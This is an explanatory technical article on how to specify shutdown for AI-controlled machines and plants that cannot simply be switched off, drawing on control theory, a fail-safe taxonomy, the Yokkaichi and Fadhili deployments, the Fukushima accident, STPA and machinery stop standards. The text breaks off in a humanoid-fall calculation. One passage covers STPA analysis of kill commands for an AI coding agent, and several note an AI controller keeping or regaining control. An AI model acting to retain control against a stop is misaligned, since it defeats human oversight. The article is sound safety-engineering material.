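# Halting AI-Controlled Physical Systems That Have No Safe Stopped State

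## What it means to stop a controlled machine

Many machines work only because software or electronics repeatedly reads instruments, works out a correction and moves a motor or a valve. In a growing number of machines an AI system does this job, and the people who buy, run or regulate them want to be able to shut the AI off. For a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, that is usually simple. Cutting the power typically leaves the arm in a safe state, because its base holds it. A walking robot, however, stands only as long as its motors keep correcting its balance. Boston Dynamics warns in *Robot Services*, part of the developer documentation for its four-legged robot Spot, that cutting motor power abruptly will make the robot drop. A humanoid robot topples when its motors lose power, and according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, the fall can be more dangerous than whatever prompted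 the stop.

Aircraft in flight, power grids, some chemical reactors and hospital ventilators resemble the walking robot more than the arm. A regulator or a customer may still write that the AI controlling one of them must be "able to be shut down". What should that phrase require when it is dangerous for the system to be off? The question is harder than it has to be because, in everyday speech, people don't distinguish the machine from its controller and use "stop" for several different events.

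### The controller and the plant

Control engineers call the physical thing being controlled the plant, whether it is a factory, a car, a power grid or the sugar level in a patient's blood. The controller is the software or device that works out what the plant should do next. Sensors send measurements from the plant to the controller, and actuators (motors, valves, pumps) carry out the controller's commands.

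Home heating has all four parts. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures 18 and switches the boiler on. It measures the temperature again a little later and switches the boiler off when the room is warm enough. This is a feedback loop because each action affects the next measurement, which affects the next action.

Industrial plants mostly use a more refined version called PID control, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, traces to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. The controller takes the deviation *e* between the target and the measured value and adds up three terms: one in proportion to the deviation now, one in proportion to the deviation accumulated so far, and one in proportion to how fast the deviation is changing. In symbols, the command is

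$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

where engineers choose the three constants to suit the plant. An AI controller sits in the same place in the loop. It too takes in measurements and puts out commands, but training has fixed the rule that connects them, and the rule may have no form that an engineer can read off as three terms.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a steer-by-wire car in which an electronic control unit calculates the torque needed to turn the wheels to the desired angle and divides it between two motors. Switching off the control unit at 100 kilometres an hour breaks the control loop and leaves the computer in a harmless state, but the car is still moving at that speed. The paper credits the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz with the general point that a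 safe state is a condition of the controlled object and can't be determined from the computer's condition alone. A shutdown requirement that describes only the software therefore omits the physical system, which is what can hurt someone.

### Three events that people call stopping

The statement that an AI controller "stopped" can mean that its computation ended, that its authority to command the actuators ended, or that the plant came to rest. Any of these can happen without the other two. These distinctions apply to a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where an AI has been setting two valves since January 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and belongs to ENEOS Materials (the chemical company JSR owned it until April 2022).

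For six months before the AI controlled the valves, it only recommended settings. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The column kept producing while the AI ran without any authority over it. Engineers could return to this arrangement if they came to distrust the AI's commands but still wanted to see what it would have done.

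Ending the computation doesn't stop the column either. In Yokogawa's customer account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had no worries about the project because "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation." A DCS, or distributed control system, is the ordinary computer system operators use to run a plant.

If the AI program crashes at night while the control system is still configured to take valve settings from it, the valves may stay where the last command left them, unless engineers have set another default. The column then drifts as the weather and the incoming material change. JSR and Yokogawa seem to have anticipated this kind of failure, since they planned their responses to AI malfunctions before letting the AI control the real plant.

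The plant can also stop while the AI is still running. Yokogawa's control system works alongside emergency shutoff devices, which can halt the process whatever the AI is doing. The AI could then keep issuing settings for a column that has stopped distilling. If it still had control authority at restart, it would be controlling the column again, in conditions its training may never have covered.

On some machines, the designers have deliberately linked two of these events. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* relies on one or more computers outside the robot, which must keep sending check-in messages. If one of them stops checking in, or denies Spot the authority to operate, the robot turns off its motor power, either at once or after trying to stop and sit down. Taking authority away from the AI at Yokkaichi leaves the plant running, whereas taking it away from Spot cuts the motor power and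 puts the robot on the ground. Both designs satisfy the requirement "The operator shall be able to stop the AI."

### Safe states and ways of failing

Engineers haven't always been consistent in the terms they use for how a machine behaves after a failure. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and found many publications that used "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" without defining them, and others whose definitions conflicted. Kopetz, for instance, calls a system fail-operational if it keeps up a minimal level of service after a failure, which other writers would call degraded. Stolte and colleagues base their own taxonomy on the safe state, which they define as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". A car parked on a driveway with the handbrake on is in a safe state, but the same car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway probably is not.

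They then ask two things about a system that is suffering from some combination of faults *f*. One is whether the system stays in a safe state, and if so whether it still does its specified job. They write the answer as *o(f)*: 1 if the system is safe and still doing its job, 0 if it is safe and no longer doing it, and −1 otherwise. The other is how the performance still available, *p*ₐ(*f*), compares with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, that a faultless system should deliver. The definitions follow:

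- A system is **fail-safe** for *f* if it ceases its specified function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it stays safe, so that *o(f)* = 0. An electric kettle whose automatic switch has broken, and whose thermal cut-out turns off the element when the water has boiled away, is fail-safe for the broken switch.
- It is **fail-degraded** for *f* if it still provides its function, safely but below nominal performance: *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙₒₘ. Stolte and colleagues' example is the limp-home mode of a car engine, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.
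- It is **fail-operational** for *f* if it still provides its function, safely and with at least nominal performance: *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ. A laptop whose charger dies and which carries on at full speed from its battery fits, for as long as the battery lasts.

Anything with *o(f)* = −1 is fail-unsafe.

The definitions don't say how long a safe state must last, and a safe state may need active maintenance. A drone hovering over an empty field poses little risk, but only while its controller works and its battery lasts. For a shutdown provision, the more useful notion is the *safe stopped state*, a safe state that lasts with the controller off and no further action. A parked car is already in one, while the hovering drone has to land first.

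Each label also applies only to particular faults. Stolte and colleagues argue that a single combination of faults outside the covered set invalidates a label given to the whole system, and they admit that knowing every combination is "challenging to say the least". They report a similar rule from the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. A supplier who claims that "the controller is fail-safe" therefore also needs to specify the failures and situations covered.

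The label that fits a component may not fit the whole system. Suppose that, in the car with two steering motors, motor A responds to a fault by producing no torque. Motor A is fail-safe. If motor B alone can deliver all the torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If B can deliver less than that, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. In a car without motor B, the same response from motor A would leave the driver without steering, possibly in the middle of a bend. Likewise, when an AI controller shuts itself down after detecting a fault, the system stays safe only if something else can take control.

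Brettin, Salem and colleagues apply these definitions to cars that a person drives over a radio link, where the main concern is losing the connection, in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). They distinguish the safe state from the *minimal risk condition*, which is the stable stopped condition an automated vehicle brings itself to when it can't or shouldn't continue. The two differ because stopping may still leave more risk than is acceptable.

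An important limit of the taxonomy for AI is that it deals with faults, meaning abnormal conditions that can make a part fail. It also rests on the assumption that the designers have specified the system sufficiently and considered all of its technological limitations. A learned controller with working hardware and correct code can still put out a bad command in a situation its training did not prepare it for. No fault in that sense has occurred, so there is no *f* to classify. Stolte and colleagues say that their definition of the safe state covers such cases too, and leave extending the rest of the taxonomy to future work. They also doubt whether engineers can list faults as separate, countable items in complex systems. Someone specifying a shutdown for an AI controller can use the vocabulary, but should add "the controller is working as built and its commands are wrong" to the list of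 events that the shutdown has to handle.

### Where AI controls physical plant today

The Yokkaichi column is the best-documented case. Its controller is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned by trial and reward on a simulator of the plant. Conventional control had failed at this task, so operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or a change in temperature could upset the balance. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI set both valves for 840 hours without a manual takeover. The owner formally adopted it in March 2023, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control.

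Those figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same AI model could stay in use after maintenance work modified the plant, but the customer account describes a new, more stable version starting up after a maintenance shutdown in April 2022. Both may be true if they refer to different shutdowns. Either way, plants and models change, and a test of the stop covers only the model and the plant as they were when the test was run.

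Most of the old control system is still in place under the AI. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restrict what the AI may command. The plant's alarms stay active, and so do its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators can switch the AI off at any time.

The weak point, if there is one, is the return to normal operation. Ordinary automation couldn't control these two valves, so normal operation means a skilled person adjusting them every 15 minutes. That interval suggests that the column is slow enough for an orderly handover. But Yokogawa promotes the AI partly as a way to avoid needing highly experienced operators around the clock, and the plant's owner lists the retirement of such operators among its difficulties. During the 35-day run, operators who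 knew the column well enough to be nervous phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Operators who have only ever watched the AI do the job may be able to switch it off just as easily but find the column much harder to run afterwards.

A larger installation followed at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where the oil company Aramco uses several coordinated AI agents of the same type. Yokogawa announced it in October 2025. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* says the agents control the plant's acid gas removal "directly and autonomously". This stage uses a chemical solvent to strip corrosive gases out of the raw natural gas. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator and brought them in section by section. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a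 new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's existing safety and interlock functions remained fully intact beneath the agents, and that in preliminary results the plant used 10 to 15 percent less solvent and steam. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

Many industrial AI systems advise operators rather than control equipment. The German chemical company Evonik runs AI models in live production at Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that, under the published method, operators review each recommendation before adjusting anything. If these models are shut off, operators lose only that advice. Evonik is also working on sending the results to the control system automatically, and the same software will then need a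 different shutdown provision.

The people at Yokkaichi can switch off their AI because the column can carry on without it for a while and somebody on site knows how to run it. A driverless car has no driver to take over. Brettin and colleagues describe how remote staff at companies such as Waymo and Zoox help a car that has met a situation it can't manage by sending it waypoints or similar advice, while the automated system on board still does the driving. Beneath that system, ordinary motion control turns a planned path into steering and braking, but something has to supply the path. In the research vehicle that Stolte and colleagues use as an example, a separate function called Safe Halt can do this, using an emergency path that the main system has planned in advance and its own check for obstacles along the way. Before designers can switch off the AI in a moving car, they have to find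 out whether there is any condition in which the car can be left with nothing in control, and how it would get there.

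## Finding out whether a safe stopped state exists

Whether a machine can safely go without control depends mainly on its physics, so engineers can look into the matter before they know anything about the AI that will run it. Four questions cover most of the ground:

1. What energy or hazardous material remains in the plant when control ends?
2. What must something keep supplying to the plant?
3. Who depends on its output?
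4. How long does it take before harm follows?

### Working through the questions

Energy can remain in a plant as motion, height, pressure, heat, electric charge or unreacted chemicals. For each, engineers need to know what contains it once the controller is off. In a factory arm, the base and the joint brakes do this. Some of what remains is easy to overlook because it has already left the machine. Insulin that a pump has delivered keeps lowering the patient's blood sugar after the pump stops. Some chemical mixtures keep heating themselves even when every motor in the building is off.

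Plants may also need a continuous supply of something, such as cooling water, lift, oxygen or the small corrections that keep a robot upright. The list of these needs should include whatever the stop itself uses, such as air pressure for some brakes and electricity for the instruments of the people supervising the shutdown.

Stopping a system can harm people who depend on its output, often somewhere else, even when the machine itself is safe. A power station that disconnects itself may be in working order while the frequency falls for everyone still on the grid. A patient on a ventilator that loses power may be unable to breathe. A company that supplies one component may not know who depends on the whole system, so the buyer usually has to find out.

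Process engineers have a name for the time available, the *process safety time*. It is the time between a failure of control and the harm that the failure causes if nothing intervenes. Everything involved in the shutdown has to fit inside it:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{process safety}}$$

The time available to respond starts running at the failure, which may come well before the first alarm. People also tend to forget to count the time it takes to decide. The operators at Yokkaichi had time to phone a manager first because a distillation column changes slowly, but a humanoid robot would fall before anyone answered the phone.

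### Four classes of plant

The answers sort plants into four classes:

- **Rest is safe.** Nothing dangerous remains, or something passive contains it, and nobody urgently needs the output. Cutting the power is enough.
- **Rest is safe if the plant reaches it in a controlled way.** A safe stopped state exists, but the controller or a substitute has to bring the plant there.
- **Only lower-risk conditions exist, for a limited time.** No safe stopped state is within reach. The plant can wait in a less dangerous condition while its battery, fuel or water lasts.
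- **The service must continue.** Harm comes from the absence of something the plant provides or receives, so a replacement has to be running before the old controller goes off.

A class describes a plant in a particular condition, so one plant can appear in more than one class. For example, Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan had a backup cooling system with enough water for eight hours, according to the IAEA's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). The shut-down reactor was in a lower-risk condition for a limited time while that system worked, but it urgently needed cooling from elsewhere without it.

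The times below assume that control simply ends and nothing takes over. Those for falling objects ignore air resistance.

| System and condition | Class | Rough time to harm | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm with joint brakes, nothing in its gripper | Rest is safe | No deadline | Base and brakes hold it |
| Same arm, holding a part 1 m above a bench in a gripper that needs power | Safe if reached in a controlled way | 0.45 seconds | Free fall over 1 m |
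| Standing humanoid | Safe if reached in a controlled way | About 0.4 seconds at the earliest | Free fall from a hip height of 0.9 m |
| Car at 100 km/h, 50 m before a bend | Safe if reached in a controlled way | 1.8 seconds | Distance divided by speed |
| Yokkaichi column without its AI | Safe if reached in a controlled way | Probably more than 15 minutes | Interval at which operators used to adjust the valves |
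| Drone hovering 30 m above a crowd | Lower-risk conditions only | 2.5 seconds | Free fall over 30 m |
| Reactor like Unit 1 after shutdown, on backup cooling | Lower-risk conditions only | 8 hours until the water needs refilling | IAEA, design figure |
| Unit 1 after shutdown, with no cooling | Service must continue | About 6 hours at most | IAEA, from the accident |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and an engineer setting a real limit would simulate the plant. They still show that a long process safety time doesn't imply a small hazard. The reactor allows the most time of any dangerous entry in the table, and its failure does the most damage.

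### A worked case: the heat of a reactor after shutdown

A nuclear power station keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it does not belong in the easiest class, though it may seem to at first. Inserting the control rods ends the chain reaction, and other power stations can usually make up the missing electricity. But splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments that continue to produce heat, which the control rods cannot stop. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) puts this *decay heat* at 6 to 7 percent of full power immediately after a shutdown.

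A common approximation gives the decay heat *P* as a fraction of the power before shutdown, *P*₀:

$$\frac{P}{P_0} = 0.0622\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

Here *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Engineers call this the Way–Wigner formula, after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner. Argonne National Laboratory checked two papers cited for the formula and reported that neither appears to contain it.

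For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat and has run for a year, *T* is about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, *t* is 3,600 seconds. The first term in the brackets is then 0.194 and the second is 0.032. Their difference, 0.163, multiplied by 0.0622 gives 0.0101, so the reactor still produces about 1 percent of full power, or 30 megawatts. Boiling away a kilogram of water at atmospheric pressure takes about 2.26 megajoules, so the core can boil off about 13 kilograms a second, or 48 tonnes an hour.

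| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled off per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 181 MW | 290 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 48 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 21 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW | 11 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW | 6 tonnes |

The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly, because time enters the formula only to the power of −0.2. The total over the first day is roughly 690 tonnes of water. The formula is too crude for sizing a real cooling system, but engineers can use a detailed standard such as ISO's *Nuclear energy — Light water reactors — Decay heat power in non-recycled nuclear fuels*, which covers different levels of enrichment and amounts of energy already drawn from the fuel.

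We can now answer the four questions for the reactor. Once stopped, it still has a heat source that nobody can switch off. The plant needs water, and usually electricity to pump the water and read the gauges. Customers can do without the station's electricity, but people living nearby depend on its cooling. If cooling stopped, harm would follow within hours. It is therefore safe to stop the controller that generates electricity, but not the one that runs the cooling.

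### Fukushima Daiichi

Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were running at full power on 11 March 2011 when sensors detected an earthquake and all three reactors shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake also cut the power lines to the site, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami that rose to a height of 14 to 15 metres on the shore overwhelmed seawalls built for one of 5.5 metres. It flooded the generators or their connections, and Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries within 10 to 15 minutes. The fuel in Units 1 to 3 overheated and melted, even though all three reactors would have passed a test of the requirement "the reactor shall shut down automatically in an earthquake".

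The IAEA's account of Unit 1 is especially useful for specifying a shutdown. The unit's backup cooling system, the isolation condenser, passed steam from the reactor through tubes in a tank of colder water, and the condensed water flowed back by gravity, without a pump. After the earthquake it cooled the reactor so fast that operators stopped it by hand, because their procedures required them to protect the reactor vessel from thermal stress. They then used one of its two loops to keep the cooling rate in the permitted range, and had just stopped it again when the tsunami struck.

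Without working instruments, they couldn't tell which valves were open. Some indicator lamps came back about two and a half hours later and showed that the control valves were closed. Opening these didn't restart the condenser, which indicated that other valves, inside the containment vessel, had also closed. Those valves were designed to close when they lost control power. That is a sensible default for valves meant to seal the containment, but it also shut off the cooling. In the terms used by Stolte and colleagues, the valves were fail-safe for sealing the containment, but the loss of cooling left the reactor in an unsafe state.

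Workers did not get water in by other means until 04:00 the next morning, about 12.5 hours after the loss of power. For the next five and a half hours, a single fire truck that held one tonne of water supplied the reactor, driving back to a tank whenever it was empty. Unit 1 was a small reactor, with a thermal power of about 1,380 megawatts, but the Way–Wigner formula suggests it could still boil off about 12 tonnes of water an hour by then.

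Unit 5, on the same site, also lost its AC power, but it had been in planned shutdown before the earthquake. Its decay heat took about 10 hours to raise the pressure enough to open a relief valve. After about 16.5 hours, the staff connected it to a diesel generator at Unit 6 that had survived the flood, through a link the operator had installed nearly a decade earlier. The tsunami also flooded a building that held old fuel in dry storage casks, without significant effect on the casks or the fuel. That fuel had cooled long enough that it no longer needed pumps, so it had a safe stopped state.

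TEPCO, which runs the plant, describes the aim of cooling as "cold shutdown", in which the water in the reactor is below 100 °C. Keeping it there still requires removing decay heat, so cold shutdown is a safe state but not a safe stopped state. On 16 December 2011, nine months after the shutdown, Japan's authorities announced that Units 1 to 3 had met the conditions for cold shutdown, under a definition written only for this plant.

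### When "stop" is the unsafe command

Stopping the condenser was correct while the plant had power, and disastrous once the power failed. Engineers can look for commands like this in advance with a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They draw the controllers and the plant as a hierarchy, list the commands that each controller can send, and look for the circumstances in which each command leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, give four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

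- The controller doesn't give it when the plant needs it.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- A command that lasts for some time ends too soon or goes on too long.

The handbook's main example is the computer that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes. Braking is appropriate after landing but dangerous during a normal take-off, especially once the aircraft has passed V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer count on stopping on the runway. The handbook applies the same analysis to switching the brake computer off. The crew can cause a hazard by leaving it on when the brakes behave abnormally, by switching it off when it is working properly and the wheels need its anti-skid function, or by switching it off before it has finished braking. These actions still count as unsafe when there is a backup, because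 the analysis assumes the worst case, in which the backup may fail too.

In a training example from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), closing a chemical reactor's water valve is unsafe while the catalyst valve is still open, so the order of the steps matters. A stop can also come too late, as it did when a Lufthansa Airbus crashed at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft landed one side first, in a crosswind on a wet runway. The software blocked reverse thrust until sensor readings met its conditions for being on the ground, which included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut. According to slides by Thomas (2018), this took nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

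*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. It counts the kill command as unsafe if staff withhold it when the agent has stopped responding, send it while the agent is working normally, send it too early, before anyone knows that the agent is unresponsive, or send it too late, after the agent has produced harmful output. In one scenario, the kill command arrives during a multi-step operation, after the agent has removed something but before it has put in the replacement. A maintenance robot stopped between removing a part and replacing it could leave a pipe open.

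The same steps work for the Yokkaichi column. Suppose the command is "stop taking valve settings from the AI", and the operators then adjust the valves by hand. The analysis might turn up the following cases:

- *Not given.* A level sensor sticks, and the AI keeps moving the valves to correct a level that isn't real. The operators leave it on because its odd-looking moves have turned out well before.
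- *Given.* The AI is working properly on a night of heavy rain, and an operator switches it off although nobody on the shift has run the column by hand.
- *In the wrong order.* An operator ends the AI program before putting the valves under manual control, and they stay where the last command left them.
- *Too late.* The level has drifted so far that adjusting the valves by hand can't bring it back, and only an emergency shutdown of the column is left.

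The fourth type of unsafe command doesn't apply, because switching the AI off is a single act with no duration. The *STPA Handbook* deals with this by also analysing the command that switches the controller back on. At Yokkaichi, that analysis would bring up the problem of the AI regaining control at a restart.

Analysts then turn each unsafe case into a constraint, such as "the operator shall put both valves under manual control before ending the AI program". The first two cases are harder to convert when they happen together. If the sensor sticks on a night when nobody present can run the column, leaving the AI on and switching it off are both unsafe. No rule about when to press the button solves that, so the plant needs another fallback, such as a trained operator on every shift or a procedure for bringing the column to rest.

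STPA identifies ways a stop can go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The handbook describes its four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each could occur. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same material. They also used a language model to generate their candidate scenarios, and warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

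### When the same machine changes class

The robot arm appears twice in the table of classes because carrying a load changes whether it has a safe stopped state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that abruptly cutting power to the joints can make an arm drop its load. The survey suggests alternatives such as slowing the arm under control, keeping hold of the load, or fitting a brake or other mechanical support that needs no power.

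Lowering the arm before cutting its power is not a safe default when the arm is unloaded, or in every situation when it is loaded. Lowering a part by one metre at 25 centimetres a second takes four seconds. If somebody's hand is between the arm and the bench, the arm keeps moving towards it during that time, and an immediate stop would have been better. A shutdown requirement therefore has to name the conditions under which each kind of stop applies, and the machine needs a reliable way of telling those conditions apart. An AI controller's own estimate of whether it is holding something is weak evidence, because a mistake in that estimate may be the reason for stopping it.

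Changing the hardware may be simpler. A spring-closed gripper keeps its grip without power, and brakes on the joints hold the arm in place. If both are strong enough for the load, the arm is in the class where rest is safe with or without a load, and the stop no longer depends on software detecting whether it has one. This is true only while the arm keeps the same gripper and range of loads. *Physical AI* lists new payloads, wear, repairs and updates to the learned controller among the changes that can invalidate earlier safety tests.

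## Choosing how the power is cut: stop categories and emergency stops

Once designers know what their machine does without power, they can decide how a stop should cut the power. For factory machines, they can choose from three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard on the electrical equipment of machines. Two of these categories end with the power off, so they suit machines with a safe stopped state.

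### Three ways to stop a motor

In a **category 0** stop, a motor turning a heavy roller loses power at once, and the roller keeps turning until friction or a mechanical brake stops it. In many such brakes, electricity holds the brake open against a spring, so the brake closes if the electricity fails. In a **category 1** stop, the motor stays powered while it slows the roller and loses power only when the roller is still. A **category 2** stop slows the roller in the same way, but the power stays on afterwards and the motor actively holds its position.

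The electronics that feed the motor, known as the drive, often carry out the stop. IEC 61800-5-2 defines safety functions for drives, and DGUV, the German social accident insurance body, matches three of them to the categories:

| Category | Drive function | While the load is slowing | Once it is still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | No motor torque; the load coasts unless a brake acts | No motor torque |
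| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Motor slows the load | Drive switches to safe torque off |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Motor slows the load | Motor stays powered and resists outside forces |

Manufacturers don't always match stop categories to drive functions in this way. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes category 2 stops on the company's robot arms as either SS1 or SS2, so a buyer should ask for the drive function as well as the category number.

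The stop category also affects the arm's path. In a category 0 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on that path until it stops. An arm reaching into a press may therefore be safer with category 1, even though it loses power later.

A Category 1 stop can leave a faulty AI in control of the machine until the torque is removed. DGUV describes two versions of SS1. In one, the drive monitors the slowdown and removes the torque at standstill. In the other, it removes the torque after a fixed delay, during which the ordinary controller may be doing the braking with nothing checking it. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre a second and the delay is half a second. If the arm slows evenly to a stop, it travels 25 centimetres. If a faulty controller instead accelerates it at 5 metres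 per second squared, it travels 1.1 metres and is moving at 3.5 metres a second when the torque is removed. A specification for an AI-controlled machine should therefore require the drive to do the braking without the AI, and to remove the torque early if the speed doesn't fall as planned.

### What an emergency stop has to do

An emergency stop is a stop that one human action starts, usually a press on a red button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known by its number, ISO 13850, sets out how it must behave:

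- It is available at all times and overrides every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protection such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.
- It stays in force until somebody resets it by hand. Until then, no start command has any effect on whatever it stopped.
- The reset itself does not start the machine.
- It stops hazardous movements without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention.
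- Nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button.

For an AI-controlled machine, "no start command" has to include the AI's own commands, and the reset should leave the AI without authority until a person deliberately restores it. Otherwise the AI could regain control at a restart, as it could at Yokkaichi.

ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safety functions, not a substitute for them. That seems right, because the button works only if a person notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it in time. The button also doesn't make a machine safe to repair. Safe torque off keeps the motor from turning, but DGUV warns that it may not protect against electric shock, so maintenance staff still have to disconnect the supply.

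An emergency stop button normally stops the whole machine. ISO allows it to stop less equipment where stopping everything linked to the machine could create further hazards. If one AI runs a welding arm, a conveyor and the fan that removes the fumes, the button should stop the arm and probably leave the fan on. The hazards should determine what the button stops, and the AI may control much more than that.

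On the electrical side, IEC 60204-1 allows only category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop. Designers choose between the two based on a risk assessment, according to the clause as quoted in a product manual from the motor maker JVL.

Anyone citing these standards in a contract should give the edition, since one is being revised and another is under review. The current edition of IEC 60204-1 is the sixth, from 2016, which added requirements on safe torque off. IEC (2026) sells it with a 2021 amendment. IEC moved a draft of the seventh edition forward in February 2026 and aims to have a version ready for voting by 30 November. The current edition of ISO 13850 is the third, from 2015. Its periodic review began in October 2025, and the British standards body BSI still listed it as "Current, Under Review" in August 2026.

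### Choosing between category 0 and category 1

To choose a stop category, designers first list whatever would keep moving, fall or let go if all power disappeared. If nothing on the list can hurt anyone, category 0 is enough, and it has the fewest parts that can fail. If something can, they check whether a few seconds of power would remove the danger, which would favour category 1. Finally, they check what holds the machine after the power has gone, because category 1 also ends with the power off.

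A saw blade is dangerous because it can keep spinning after the power is cut. Suppose that a blade turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute, and that it stops in 60 seconds by friction alone (category 0) or in five seconds when the motor brakes it (category 1). If it slows evenly, it makes 1,500 more turns in category 0 and 125 in category 1. Category 1 is the better choice if the drive works. If the power supply fails, the motor can't brake and the blade coasts for the full minute. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* includes a warning to keep people out of the area while a machine coasts down. A guard that stays locked until the blade is still would keep them out more reliably.

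**A vertical axis**, such as a hoist or the upright slide of a machine tool, drops its load if nothing holds it. If the brake takes a tenth of a second to close after a category 0 stop, the load can fall about 5 centimetres and reach a speed of 1 metre a second before the brake acts. In a category 1 stop, the motor brings the load to rest and can hold it until the brake has closed. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) prefers category 1 for these axes, including for emergency stops, if the risk assessment permits it, because it reduces brake wear.

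The brake then carries the whole load, and wear or oil can weaken it. DGUV recommends a second, redundant means of holding the axis where people regularly work under it. Where a worker only reaches in briefly with a hand, DGUV accepts a single brake that the machine tests automatically at least every eight hours or once a shift. The test measures how well the brake holds a stationary load, so a brake that passes can still take longer than before to stop a moving one. If the test finds a fault, the axis should immediately move to a safe position, as far as it still can, because the brake can no longer be relied on to hold it.

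When a magnet or gripper is holding a load, an emergency stop should cut only some of the power. IEC's rule concerns the actuators that can cause a hazardous situation, and ISO notes that a magnetic chuck, which clamps a workpiece by magnetism, may have to keep operating during an emergency stop. The arm's joints can lose power in category 0 or 1 while the magnet stays on. An ordinary electromagnet still drops its load in a blackout, so a load held above people needs a battery or a grip that works without power. A gripper may also close on somebody's hand, so the machine needs a separate way to release a trapped person, which the emergency stop must not disable.

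### What category 2 leaves exposed

Category 2 is useful when a machine has to stay exactly where it is. DGUV gives the example of a machine tool during set-up, when a worker measures a position by hand. Without power, the machine would lose its accurate position, so the motor has to keep holding it.

The worker's safety then depends on the drive, the position sensor and the power supply all continuing to work. If the sensor gives a false reading, the motor may move to correct an error that doesn't exist. The monitoring in SS2 reduces this risk, but the motor can still move. A power failure also ends the holding force, so a vertical axis may fall.

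wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor maker, puts the rule plainly: category 2 may not be used for a shutdown in the event of danger. The reason is easy to see. People press an emergency stop when they don't yet know what has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the drive or the controller. Category 2 would leave the suspect equipment powered, with somebody possibly reaching in to help.

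### Robots that fall when the power goes

A humanoid robot needs power to stand, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. A category 2 stop keeps it upright but isn't allowed as an emergency stop. A category 1 stop works only if the robot can get down safely before the power is cut.

The example circuits in DGUV's guide to drives are based on the assumption that a machine is safe without power. The later German edition, *Sichere Antriebssteuerungen mit Frequenzumrichtern* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2018), keeps this assumption and gives separate advice on loads that must be held up. A designer who copies one of these circuits into a walking robot is therefore also assuming that the robot is safe without power.

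The size of the hazard is easy to estimate. Treat a robot weighing 80 kilograms and standing 1.7 metres tall as a stiff, uniform rod that topples about its feet. Its centre of mass drops 0.85 metres, which releases about 670 joules. Setting the lost height energy equal to the energy of rotation gives the speed of the head when it reaches the floor:

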